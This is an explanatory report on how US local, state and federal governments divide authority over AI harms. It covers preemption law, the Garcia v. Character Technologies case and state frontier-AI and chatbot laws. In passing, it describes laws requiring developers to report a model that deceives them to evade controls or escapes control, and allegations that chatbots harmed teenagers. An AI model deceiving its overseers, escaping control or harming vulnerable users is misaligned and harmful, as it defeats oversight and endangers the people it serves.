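# Local, State and Federal Authority over AI Harms in the United States

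## Which governments can make AI rules in the United States

Three levels of government make law in the United States: the federal government, the fifty states, and roughly 90,000 local governments, including cities, counties and school districts. All three have begun to write rules for artificial intelligence (AI), but their powers to do so differ greatly. A handful of companies, most of them in California, build the leading AI systems, and people all over the country use them. The government closest to a harm therefore often has little power over the company whose product contributed to it. A government with enough power to make a company change its product usually changes it for millions of people who have no vote there. Legal scholars call this problem AI federalism.

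### A death in Florida

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of exchanges with chatbots on Character.AI, according to the lawsuit that Legal Newsline reported on the following year. Character Technologies, a California start-up, built and ran the app, on which users talk with artificial characters. Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had supplied the start-up with computing power and later paid to license its model. She alleges that Sewell became addicted to the app within a couple of months, quit his basketball team, and was exchanging messages with a character from *Game of Thrones* moments before he shot himself. The judge had to accept these allegations as true in deciding whether the case could proceed.

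The plaintiff in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* sued in federal court but relied on Florida's rules on defective products and wrongful death, and on its statute against deceptive and unfair trade practices. Federal courts often hear suits between citizens of different states, and they apply state law in those cases. In a 2025 order, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's claims go ahead.

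The court in Florida, where the death occurred, had power over the company, but its power over the two founders who designed the product was less certain. A court can judge an out-of-state defendant only if the defendant has enough connection with the state. Garcia conceded that the court had no direct power over the founders under Florida's statute on such defendants or the Constitution's guarantee of due process. She argued instead that they had controlled the company so completely that the court should treat them and the company as one. Conway left the question open and gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence.

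A lawsuit also comes after the harm, so preventing the next one requires a rule. In 2026 the Florida Senate passed a bill to keep companion chatbots (systems that imitate an emotional bond) away from minors unless a parent consents, but the state House refused to take it up. *Florida's 'AI Bill of Rights'* (Caputo, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had contacted the House Speaker, Daniel Perez, to discourage the bill. The governor called a special session in April, and the House declined again. The Miami Herald quoted Perez as saying, "This is bigger than just one state." He added that Florida would have to act if the federal government did not.

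Character Technologies later voluntarily restricted minors' access to some features, and then went bankrupt. In October 2026, 40 state attorneys general warned the bankruptcy court that nothing required those restrictions and that a buyer of the company could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

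### What each level may do

Congress has only the powers listed in the Constitution, called enumerated powers, most of which are in Article I, section 8. The most important for AI is the power to regulate commerce among the states, which the Supreme Court interprets broadly. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Court let Congress ban people from growing marijuana at home for their own medical use because such growing, in total, affects a national market. Regulating a chatbot sold in all fifty states is much easier to justify under this power. Congress may also attach conditions to the money it grants to states. The obstacles that have kept Congress from regulating AI are therefore mostly political rather than constitutional.

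Congress may regulate companies and people, but it may not command a state legislature. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that forbade states to authorize sports betting, because the law gave orders to states and neither imposed duties on private parties nor gave them rights. Anyone drafting a federal ban on state AI laws has to avoid the same problem.

Unlike the federal government, states need no listed power to make laws. They hold what courts call the police power, a general authority to govern for the health, safety and welfare of their residents. State laws on contracts, injuries, insurance, schooling and the licensing of doctors rest on this power. Rubenstein (2025) argues in *Federalism & Algorithms* that most AI rules will fall comfortably within it, and that the absence of a federal law does not reduce it, although a federal law can displace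 a state one.

The police power still has limits. State rules must respect constitutional rights, and Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment's protection of speech barred all of Garcia's claims. Conway declined to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech. Under the Dormant Commerce Clause doctrine, courts also limit how much states may burden interstate trade, even where Congress has passed no law.

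When a state takes action against a company based elsewhere, the result can affect users in other states. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI, the California company behind ChatGPT, from developing AI models without guardrails from third parties, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. OpenAI does not develop separate models for Florida, so if the court granted the request in full, Florida's attorney general would have changed the product for users in the other forty-nine states, who have no say in choosing Florida's officials.

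Cities have the weakest position of all. The federal Constitution does not mention them, and in *Hunter v. City of Pittsburgh* (1907) the Supreme Court described them as subdivisions that a state may reshape or abolish as it pleases. How much they can do depends on which of two traditions their state follows:

- Dillon's rule takes its name from John F. Dillon, an Iowa judge who set it out in 1868. A city has only the powers that the state expressly grants, those that such a grant fairly implies, and those that the city cannot do without. Where there is reasonable doubt, the city loses.
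- Home rule reverses the starting point. The state grants its cities a general power to make local law without asking permission each time, usually in the state constitution, and Missouri was the first to do so, in 1875.

Many states mix the two, for instance by giving home rule only to larger cities. Home rule seldom protects a city from its own state legislature. Florida's constitution lets cities exercise any power for municipal purposes "except as otherwise provided by law", so the legislature can remove a subject from city control at any time. The chatbot bill that died in 2026 would also have used this authority, by limiting the AI contracts that local governments could sign, according to the Florida Senate's summary.

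Orlando could have passed an ordinance about chatbots, but the state could have overridden it, and the city would have had to enforce it against a company with no local premises to inspect. Cities can regulate more effectively where the technology has a physical presence. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) opens with the example of Portland, Oregon, which restricts private businesses' use of facial recognition in places open to the public. Land use is another example. Voters passed more than 30 ballot measures restricting data centers in November 2026, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026). But refusing a building permit for one data center doesn't affect how a chatbot running in another answers a child.

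### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and requires state judges to follow it even when their own state's law conflicts with it. Federal law can therefore preempt, or displace, state and local law. State law can also preempt city law, under state constitutions. *Federal Preemption* (2023), a Congressional Research Service legal primer for members of Congress, divides federal preemption into express and implied preemption, and divides implied preemption into field and conflict preemption.

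Express preemption occurs when the text of a federal statute or regulation rules out state law on a subject. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, forbids states to enforce laws relating to an airline's prices, routes or services, and the Supreme Court has applied it to stop state attorneys general from policing fare advertisements.

Courts can find field preemption even when no federal statute expressly overrides state law. They do so when federal regulation is so thorough, or the federal interest so dominant, that states have no room to add rules. Locomotive equipment is such a field, so a state may not set its own design rules for a locomotive part even if no federal rule addresses that part.

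Conflict preemption covers two situations. In the first, a company cannot obey both federal and state law. Federal law requires the maker of a generic drug to copy the brand-name label, so the Supreme Court held in 2011 that patients could not sue generic makers under state law for failing to print a stronger warning. In the second, called obstacle preemption, a company can obey both, but the state law would undermine the federal goal. In the usual example, *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), an injured driver argued that Honda should have fitted an airbag. Federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint, and the Court rejected the suit because a duty to install airbags would have removed that choice.

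In *Geier*, the driver's suit failed even though the preemption clause in the federal car-safety statute did not cover it. A federal AI law could likewise block some injury lawsuits like Garcia's without mentioning them.

Under the presumption against preemption, courts should not read a federal law to displace the states' historic police powers unless Congress made that purpose clear. It is hard to predict how much this would help a state defend an AI law. The Congressional Research Service lists several cases in which the Supreme Court ignored the presumption, and since a 2016 decision lower courts have disagreed about whether it applies to express preemption clauses. The outcome would depend largely on the exact words Congress chose.

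Federal law can leave states more or less room to make their own rules. A federal floor is a national minimum that states may exceed. The federal minimum wage, for example, is $7.25 an hour, and many states require more. A federal ceiling is a national rule that states may not exceed. The Federal Meat Inspection Act bars states from adding requirements for how federally inspected slaughterhouses operate, and in 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that California could not enforce its stricter rules on pigs too weak to walk at those plants.

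A moratorium bans states and localities, for a set time, from making or enforcing a class of laws. Unlike a ceiling, it need not replace those laws with a federal rule. In 1998 Congress imposed a three-year moratorium on new state and local taxes on internet access, renewed it repeatedly, and made it permanent in 2016.

Finally, a savings clause lists the state laws that a preemptive federal statute leaves in force. The federal law on employee benefit plans displaces state laws that relate to those plans, but its savings clause spares state regulation of insurance, banking and securities. The effect of a savings clause depends greatly on its wording, as Duke University (2022) notes in a guide to preemption, and a clause does not always protect the state laws it appears to cover. The statute in *Geier* had a savings clause for injury suits, but the Court held that it did not protect a suit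 that conflicted with federal policy.

The wording of a federal law matters especially to cities, because a clause that protects the laws of a "State" from preemption may or may not protect theirs. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that one such clause, on tow truck safety, covered city rules where the state had delegated its power to the city. The AI moratorium that Congress considered in 2025 would clearly have restricted cities as well as states, since the text that Hung quotes applied to any "state or political subdivision".

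### Developers and deployers

The developer is the company that builds or trains an AI system, and the deployer is the company or agency that uses it on people. If a software firm trains a program to rank job applications and a hospital uses it to hire nurses, the firm is the developer and the hospital is the deployer.

The deployer and the developer are usually in different places. The hospital has a building, a state license and local staff, so the state, and sometimes the city, can inspect and fine it. The software firm may have only customers in the state. Yet the hospital often cannot see how the program ranks people or repair it. Local and state governments can therefore enforce rules for deployers more easily, but rules for developers are more likely to address the cause of a harm.

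Federal proposals make the same distinction between developing AI and using it. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), one 2026 House bill would suspend state rules aimed at model development for three years but leave in place state laws on the deployment and use of AI. The Trump administration's legislative framework would have Congress preempt state laws on developer liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws*.

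Garcia's case suggests that the line between development and deployment may be hard to maintain. Character Technologies did both, since it trained the model and ran the app. A rule that children need a parent's consent to open an account is plainly about deployment. But the defect Garcia alleged was that the characters behaved too much like people, even imitating nervous stutters, and a rule against that would regulate how a company designs and trains the system. Google's role was even less clear. It argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app, but Conway held that Garcia had alleged enough to treat it as the maker of a component.

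### The position in December 2026

The United States has no general federal AI statute, and by June 2026 states were passing their own laws on chatbots and children, employers' use of AI, and what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe (Levy, 2026, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*). President Trump opposes having different state rules apply to the same product or company. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Trump declared that November that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", and in December he issued an executive order against state AI laws, but the Republican Congress never enacted a federal standard. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and take control in January. They plan bills on independent testing of advanced AI systems and on companies' liability for harm (Claims Journal,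 2026, *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress*), but Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules and can veto their bills. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member voted, and the morning after the election Hashim put the Democrats' likely maximum at 56 and 261.

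## Where AI harms fall and who bears the cost of preventing them

A government with the legal power to regulate AI may still not be the right one to do it. Since the 1960s, economists have studied how to divide responsibilities among governments, mostly for parks, schools and pollution. They usually conclude that a government's territory should match the area a problem affects. This is hard to apply to AI because the people a system harms often live in different places from the people who would pay to prevent the harm.

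### The matching principle

Olson's *The Principle of "Fiscal Equivalence"* (1969) gives an early version of the idea. According to *Fiscal Federalism and Political Decision Structures*, fiscal equivalence means that the area that benefits from a policy should match the territory of the government that runs and finances it. A town's streetlights meet this condition. If one county pays for a flood barrier that three others depend on, the benefits extend past its borders, and it will probably build the barrier too small.

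Wallace Oates, another economist, stated the idea more formally in 1972. His decentralization theorem holds that local governments, each choosing the right amount of a service for its own residents, do at least as well as a central government that provides the same amount everywhere. Some places want more policing or cleaner air than others, so a uniform amount is wrong for many of them. The theorem applies only if the benefits stay inside each locality and the central government treats every place alike and can't provide the service more cheaply. *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism* (Oates, 2001) notes that the size of the gain from local provision depends on how much costs differ between places and how strongly demand responds to price.

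Overseeing advanced AI is likely to cost less at the federal level, because expertise is scarce and one office can serve the whole country. Illinois has passed a law requiring audits of leading AI developers. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) argues that the state lacks the ability to run such a complex program for companies based elsewhere, while federal agencies have decades of practice writing detailed rules.

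The law professors Henry Butler and Jonathan Macey applied the same reasoning to regulation in *Externalities and the Matching Principle* (1996). Under their matching principle, the size of the area a pollution source affects should determine which level of government deals with it. They used this principle to argue for moving much federal environmental authority to the states. Esty's *Revitalizing Environmental Federalism* (1996) favored less decentralization, though it started from a similar premise, that regulators tend to ignore harms and benefits beyond their borders and so skew their comparison of costs and benefits. Esty later added, in the *New York University Law Review*, that how a government regulates generally matters much more than which government does it.

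### A two-state example

Suppose a state can set a rule of any strictness x, where zero means no rule. Each unit of strictness prevents harm worth b, so the rule prevents harm worth bx. The rule costs x²/2, so each unit costs more than the one before, as it would if companies took the cheapest precautions first. The net benefit to everyone affected is bx − x²/2. This is largest at x = b, where a little more strictness would cost as much as the harm it prevented.

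A state legislature answers only to voters in its own state. Some of its rule's effects will be spillovers, meaning benefits or costs that fall on people outside. Let s be the share of the prevented harm that would have fallen outside the state, and t the share of the cost that falls outside. A legislature that counts only its own residents maximizes (1 − s)bx − (1 − t)x²/2, so it chooses

x = b(1 − s)/(1 − t)

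With no spillovers, this equals b, the right answer for the country. If half of the prevented harm would have fallen outside the state and all of the cost falls inside, the state sets a rule half as strict as it should be. The standard example of harm falling outside a state is factory smoke that drifts over the border. If all of the harm is inside the state but half of the cost falls elsewhere, it sets a rule twice as strict as it should be, because outsiders pay for part of its residents' protection.

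When s and t are equal, the two errors cancel. A state that exports costs can therefore make a better decision if it begins to export benefits too, even though total spillover rises. *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (Koethenbuerger, 2008) reports a related result in a model of public spending, where more spillover sometimes narrows the gap between central and local provision.

Suppose one state has b = 2 and another has b = 6, perhaps because more people in the second state use the product. Assume that all costs stay in the state that sets the rule (t = 0). A rule that differs from the best one by d causes a loss of d²/2. Each state's own rule falls short by bs, so the losses are 2s² and 18s², or 20s² in total. A single national rule of 4 misses by 2 in each state, for a total loss of 4. Separate rules do better as long as 20s² is less than 4, or s is below about 0.45.

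Exporting cost causes the same loss at a smaller share than exporting harm does. If s is zero and both states export a share t of the cost, the loss from separate rules is 20(t/(1 − t))², which reaches 4 when t is only about 0.31. The difference arises because a state that exports harm can do no worse than set no rule, while a state that exports cost can set a rule that is too strict by any amount.

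The model fits wider research reasonably well. *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* (Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, 2024) reviews a two-community model in which local control is better when spillovers are weak and central control when they are strong. It also describes models in which local governments deal with spillovers efficiently on their own, for instance by making voluntary payments to one another, but treats these as exceptions. The law professor Revesz similarly argues that states would need no federal rule on interstate pollution if they could bargain with one another easily enough. Bargaining over AI would probably be hard, because it would involve fifty states and a product that changes every few months.

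The national rule in the example causes a loss of 4 only because it is uniform. If Congress could set a rule of 2 in one state and 6 in the other, there would be no loss. Oates made this point about pollution that crosses borders, where the efficient standards generally differ from place to place. But Congress would have to know what each state needs, and its members have their own constituents to please. A federal floor is a partial alternative, since it can correct states that are too lax but not those that are too strict.

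### Six AI harms

Nobody has measured s and t for most AI harms, but the table shows roughly where the cause, the victim and the cost of a rule lie in six cases. *On the Optimal Allocation of Responsibilities* points out that most models have only two levels of government. The United States has at least three, so the theory has to be extended somewhat. The same reasoning applies one level down, with the city in place of the state.

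| Harm | Where the cause lies | Who suffers | Who pays for a rule | Level that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-center noise and power demand | One site | Neighbors, for noise; customers across a power grid, for demand | The owner, its customers, and a town that loses tax revenue | City or county for noise; state or region for power |
| A robotaxi blocking a street | Software written elsewhere, and a local fleet | People on that street | The company and local riders | City or state |
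| Rent-setting software | A vendor, often elsewhere, and local landlords | Renters in one housing market | Landlords and the vendor | Metropolitan area or state |
| A biased hiring tool | A developer, often elsewhere, and an employer | Job applicants, mostly near the job | The employer, or every customer if the developer redesigns the tool | State for use; nation for design |
| A companion chatbot that harms a child | The developer's design | Children anywhere, and their families | Local users for an access rule; all users for a redesign | State for access; nation for design |
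| A catastrophe caused by a frontier model | The developer's training and safeguards | Possibly people in every country | The developer and users everywhere | Nation, or several nations together |

Data-center noise is close to what Oates called a purely local problem, such as drinking water or refuse collection. Power demand has wider effects because electricity grids cross state lines, so a large data center in one state can raise power bills in another. The Regulatory Review's *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the federal government should preserve state and local authority over electricity rates and water use, which states and localities have experience regulating. If one town refuses a data center, the company builds elsewhere and users notice nothing, but if hundreds refuse, AI services could become slower or more expensive for people with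 no vote in any of those towns.

The harms from a robotaxi fall on whoever needs the street, including ambulance crews. A city can tell the company to keep its cars off a closed road, and that rule places almost no burden on people elsewhere. A rule about how the cars recognize an emergency would change the software, and the company would probably use the new version in every city. If the change worked well, people in those other cities would benefit too. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) lists self-driving cars and mortgage-evaluation systems among the uses of AI where states have traditional advantages.

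Software that recommends rents to many landlords at once may push up rents across a whole housing market. If a city bans the software, suburban landlords competing for the same tenants can still use it. The ban imposes little cost outside the city, because the vendor can stop serving landlords in the city without changing what it sells elsewhere. A metropolitan government would best match the area affected, but most American metropolitan areas don't have one, and the state is the next best match.

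Existing law already applies to an employer that uses an AI hiring tool. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* treats biased hiring by an algorithm as an ordinary discrimination problem, which civil rights laws already address. This argument works well for employers but less well for developers. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that discrimination liability falls mainly on the employer or landlord, usually only after the harm, and that the software supplier is harder to sue.

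Children's use of chatbots has become a leading argument for state power. Mondaq's *State AGs Push Back Again Against Proposed State Law AI Ban* reports that state attorneys general cited chatbot interactions with children among their recent concerns in a letter opposing federal preemption. A parental-consent rule for accounts in Florida would mostly affect Floridians. An order to make Character.AI's characters less humanlike would probably change the product for everyone. Florida has about 7% of the country's population, so roughly 93% of both the benefit and the cost to users would then fall outside the state. Because these shares are equal, Florida would choose about the right design for the nation in the two-state model, provided that people elsewhere want the same protection.

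A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models, and laws usually define it by the amount of computation used to train it. If one helped someone release an engineered virus, people in Nebraska would be in the same danger whether the developer had trained it in California or Texas. Oates's first type of pollution is similar, because a ton of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from. He concluded that no local government can control such a problem within its own borders, so the central government should set the standard.

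### Whether state power should stop at model development

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, told a House subcommittee that developing frontier models is a national undertaking, but that states may properly regulate how the models are used within their borders (*Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*, 2025). He bases this division on three principles he attributes to the founders. The first is that the federal government alone handles matters on which the country's economic and political stability depends. The second is that a state's authority ends at its border, however large its economy. He argues that Virginia, with about a fifth of the population at the founding, had no more right than Delaware to steer national affairs. The third is that legitimate government rests on consent, and people in other states never consented to California's laws.

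Frazier (2025) argues in *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation* that "AI training is not a modular process." A farmer can raise some pigs to California's standards and others to a different standard, but a developer can't afford a separate training run for each state. A state that changes how a company trains its leading model therefore changes the model for everybody.

Others also complain that state rules impose costs beyond the state's borders. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Reason that a California agency's rules on automated decisions would force companies that operate nationwide to redesign their products. According to StateScoop, the policy analyst Adam Thierer wants Congress to start by preempting state rules on frontier models, because he thinks the rules' costs outweigh any local benefits.

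The two-state example illustrates Frazier's point if a company can make only one version of a product and so must meet the stricter state's rule in both states. The state with b = 6 chooses 6, so the state that wanted 2 also gets 6 and loses 8, which is twice the two states' combined loss under a national rule of 4. The stricter state's rule goes too far because the other state bears half of the cost but gets only a quarter of the benefit. If both states valued the protection equally, those shares would match and either state's rule would suit the other. Frazier's objection is therefore strongest where Americans disagree most about how dangerous a product is.

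The comparison changes if Congress does nothing. In the example, having no rule causes a loss of 20, compared with 8 when one strict state decides for both. But the result depends on how many states want each rule. If more than three states want 2 for each state that wants 6, imposing 6 on all of them is worse than having no rule.

Frazier rejects the idea that federal inaction on a national issue permits states to act. Rubenstein takes the opposite view, and adds that nothing in the Constitution requires regulation to be efficient. Fu and Phillips-Robins fall somewhere in between. They find the strongest case for federal rules in model development, because a few companies bear huge up-front costs and sell much the same product everywhere. But they also accept that states may step in when gridlock makes national action implausible, even in markets that suit federal control. Frazier's argument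 is weakest here, since a matching principle can identify the best government to act without showing that the others must wait for it.​ 

The argument from consent has a similar gap. Floridians have no vote in California, whether it passes a rule for chatbot developers or declines to pass one. Users also have no vote on companies' design choices. Federal rules would give everyone some say, though a state outvoted in Congress would still have to live with the result.

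A more practical objection is that a state confined to regulating use may be unable to protect its residents from injuries whose causes lie outside the state. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) raises it against the House draft that would suspend state rules on model development. The advocacy group argues that the core safety work happens before anyone uses the model, because the developer controls the training data, the fine-tuning and the safety techniques. The Center for Data Innovation's *Why Objections to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Are Wrong* (2025) takes the other side, arguing by analogy that states require cyclists to wear helmets but don't regulate how companies design bicycles.

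The helmet comparison works for some AI harms and not others. An AI product includes an interface, guardrails and other software around the trained model, and a company can often change these for users in one state without retraining anything. Parental consent, limits on late-night use and a filter for conversations about suicide could all work this way. Frazier is right that training is hard to divide by state, but that argument applies less to the rest of the product. His draft bill allows for this difference, since its definition of AI innovation generally excludes fine-tuning for specific local purposes. However, a filter may miss dangers that come from what the model learned in training, and for those the state has no equivalent of a helmet to require.

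Analysts also disagree about how much state law this line would displace. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble?* finds that roughly three-quarters of the state AI bills it examined concern uses, but warns that a law against fraud could in effect regulate development if it made developers liable for other people's misuse. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* argues that most state AI laws would survive the House draft because they regulate systems and services rather than models. Bullock doubts that a court would read the draft so narrowly.

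California does not fit the two-state model well. The state has about 12% of the country's people but most of its leading AI developers, so it bears an unusually large share of the cost of regulating them and a modest share of the harm. The model therefore predicts that California's regulation will be too lax. Its governor did veto a major bill on extreme AI risks in 2024, but the state later passed a transparency law for frontier developers, which Bullock describes as influential and light-touch. Legislators evidently consider more than their own residents' gains and losses. They may care about people elsewhere, want national attention, or think that a trusted industry will grow faster.

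### Harms beyond any nation's reach

Frazier cites AI-assisted bioweapons as a reason for federal control, but an engineered virus would cross national borders as well as state ones. If the harm from a catastrophe spread evenly across the world's population, about 96% of it would fall outside the United States. A Congress that counted only harm to Americans would then have the same incentive to regulate too little as a state whose pollution blows into its neighbors. The problem is smaller than the percentage suggests, because the American share of a very large catastrophe could justify a strict rule by itself. The rule would still be weaker than the one people everywhere would choose together, unless other countries also bore most of its cost.

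Oates concluded that global environmental problems require a global solution, and the same reasoning applies to AI. There is no world government, so countries would have to bargain, as Revesz imagined states doing over pollution. In the meantime, a national rule can do a great deal because the United States has direct authority over the leading developers within its borders. It has much less authority over a developer abroad that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, for anyone to download. If someone used such a model to attack an American city, the federal government would be dealing with a developer outside its territory, much as Florida was with a chatbot company in California, but there would be no shared federal court in which to sue.

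## What state AI laws require

Three states have passed laws meant to help prevent catastrophes caused by frontier models, though these are the AI harms least suited to state control. By December 2026, only California's law had begun to bind developers. Many more states have passed laws on particular uses of AI, such as chatbots for children or software that ranks job applicants, and many of those laws were already in force by then.

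### Three laws on frontier models

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, in September 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The New York and Illinois laws take most of their wording from California's.

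All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A threshold based on computing power leaves out any leading model trained with less. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) partly accounts for this by requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

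The laws cover only catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. This definition does not include the death of one child after months of talking to a chatbot.

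A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it assesses and reduces these risks, including risks from models it uses only internally. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments and describes the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. None of the three laws sets a level of safety that a model must reach. The developer chooses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and it breaks the law if it fails to follow its framework. A company that makes specific promises therefore takes on more legal risk than one that makes vague ones. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* partly addresses this by requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California and Illinois require them only to describe their approach.

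Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. Most of the listed incidents involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone. A developer would not have to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody was hurt. Developers must, however, report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, even if nobody is injured, provided that the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

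| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must publish | Framework and model reports | Same, with more detail in the framework | Same as California, plus audit findings |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
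| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Company filings on January 1, 2027; framework and audits on January 1, 2028 |

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the codified law in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), though JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* gives July 1, 2027. The version Hochul signed in December 2025 was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, in March 2026. An amendment, S. 8828, changed the date to January 1, 2027. Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The text of California's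 SB 53 contains no start date, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives January 1, 2026.

Illinois's audit is the largest difference between the three. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including with the developer's own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass.

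Bullock doubted that Illinois could run such a complex program. Under the law, private auditors do much of the work and large developers pay the state's administrative costs. This helps the state more with funding than with expertise, because its officials still have to judge whether an audit was any good. New York dropped an audit requirement that had been in earlier drafts of its law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California's SB 53 has no audit requirement either, but in 2026 Newsom signed separate bills relating to independent audits, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026).

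The penalties are small for a large developer, since a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of its yearly revenue. Only the state attorney general can sue for the fine. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the main penalty provisions apply only to large ones. Developers may well worry more about bad publicity, or a lawsuit that uses their broken promises as evidence, than about the fines.

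Two of the laws also restrict cities. SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted since January 1, 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and SB 315 denies home-rule cities the power to regulate frontier models. Chicago could still pass an ordinance on other kinds of AI.

Under all three laws, state officials can let developers follow a federal standard for reporting incidents instead of the state's if the federal standard is at least as strict. In Illinois, the federal standard could replace the whole act, but only if it required comparable audits.

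The texts of the three state laws mostly support the view in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that they share one template. A developer can use the same definitions and much the same documents in all three states, and if it reports every incident within 72 hours, it will also meet California's deadline. Levi and colleagues, by contrast, see the Illinois law as adding to a patchwork.

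### Laws on particular uses

California has gone furthest in regulating companion chatbots. SB 243, signed in October 2025, covers anyone who makes such a chatbot available to a user in California, according to O'Melveny's *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI* (2025). The operator must tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours that the chatbot is not human. Someone injured by a violation can sue.

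The duties in California's SB 243 began on January 1, 2026, except for the yearly reports that operators must send to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which start on July 1, 2027. The *California Tech Legislation Roundup* from EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, gives the later date as the law's start date. DLA Piper's *California delivers a new batch of AI-related legislation* (2025) notes that January 1, 2026 is the usual start date for the state's 2025 AI laws.

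Newsom signed a stricter law, SB 1119, in September 2026. It limits how long minors may talk to chatbots and requires operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). Companies that fail to act could be liable. OpenAI supported the law, which is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT.

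Republican-led Utah passed a narrower law in 2025 on chatbots that offer mental-health support. The supplier must disclose that the chatbot is AI, and generally may not sell what users tell the chatbot or other health information that identifies them.

An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in effect since January 2026, bars employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group in recruiting, hiring, promotion or dismissal. Employers must also tell people when they use AI for these decisions. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to have some hiring tools audited for bias, but the Illinois law applies statewide and covers more kinds of decisions.

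California has concentrated on current workers. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reported that Newsom had signed laws limiting how employers may use AI to fire, overrule or watch workers. He had vetoed an employment bill the year before. The legislature's bill on dismissals, SB 947, barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If they relied primarily on one, a person would have to corroborate its output. Tobey and colleagues found no other state with a similar ban on sole reliance.

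Limits on health insurers' use of AI have support in both parties. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets insurers use AI to review requests for treatment, but only a doctor or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The software must also consider the patient's own history and may not rely only on group data. A 2025 Texas law forbids firms that review treatment for insurers from using an automated system to make all or part of a decision to deny care. The federal law on employee benefit plans keeps states from applying such rules to plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most American workers who get insurance through their jobs.

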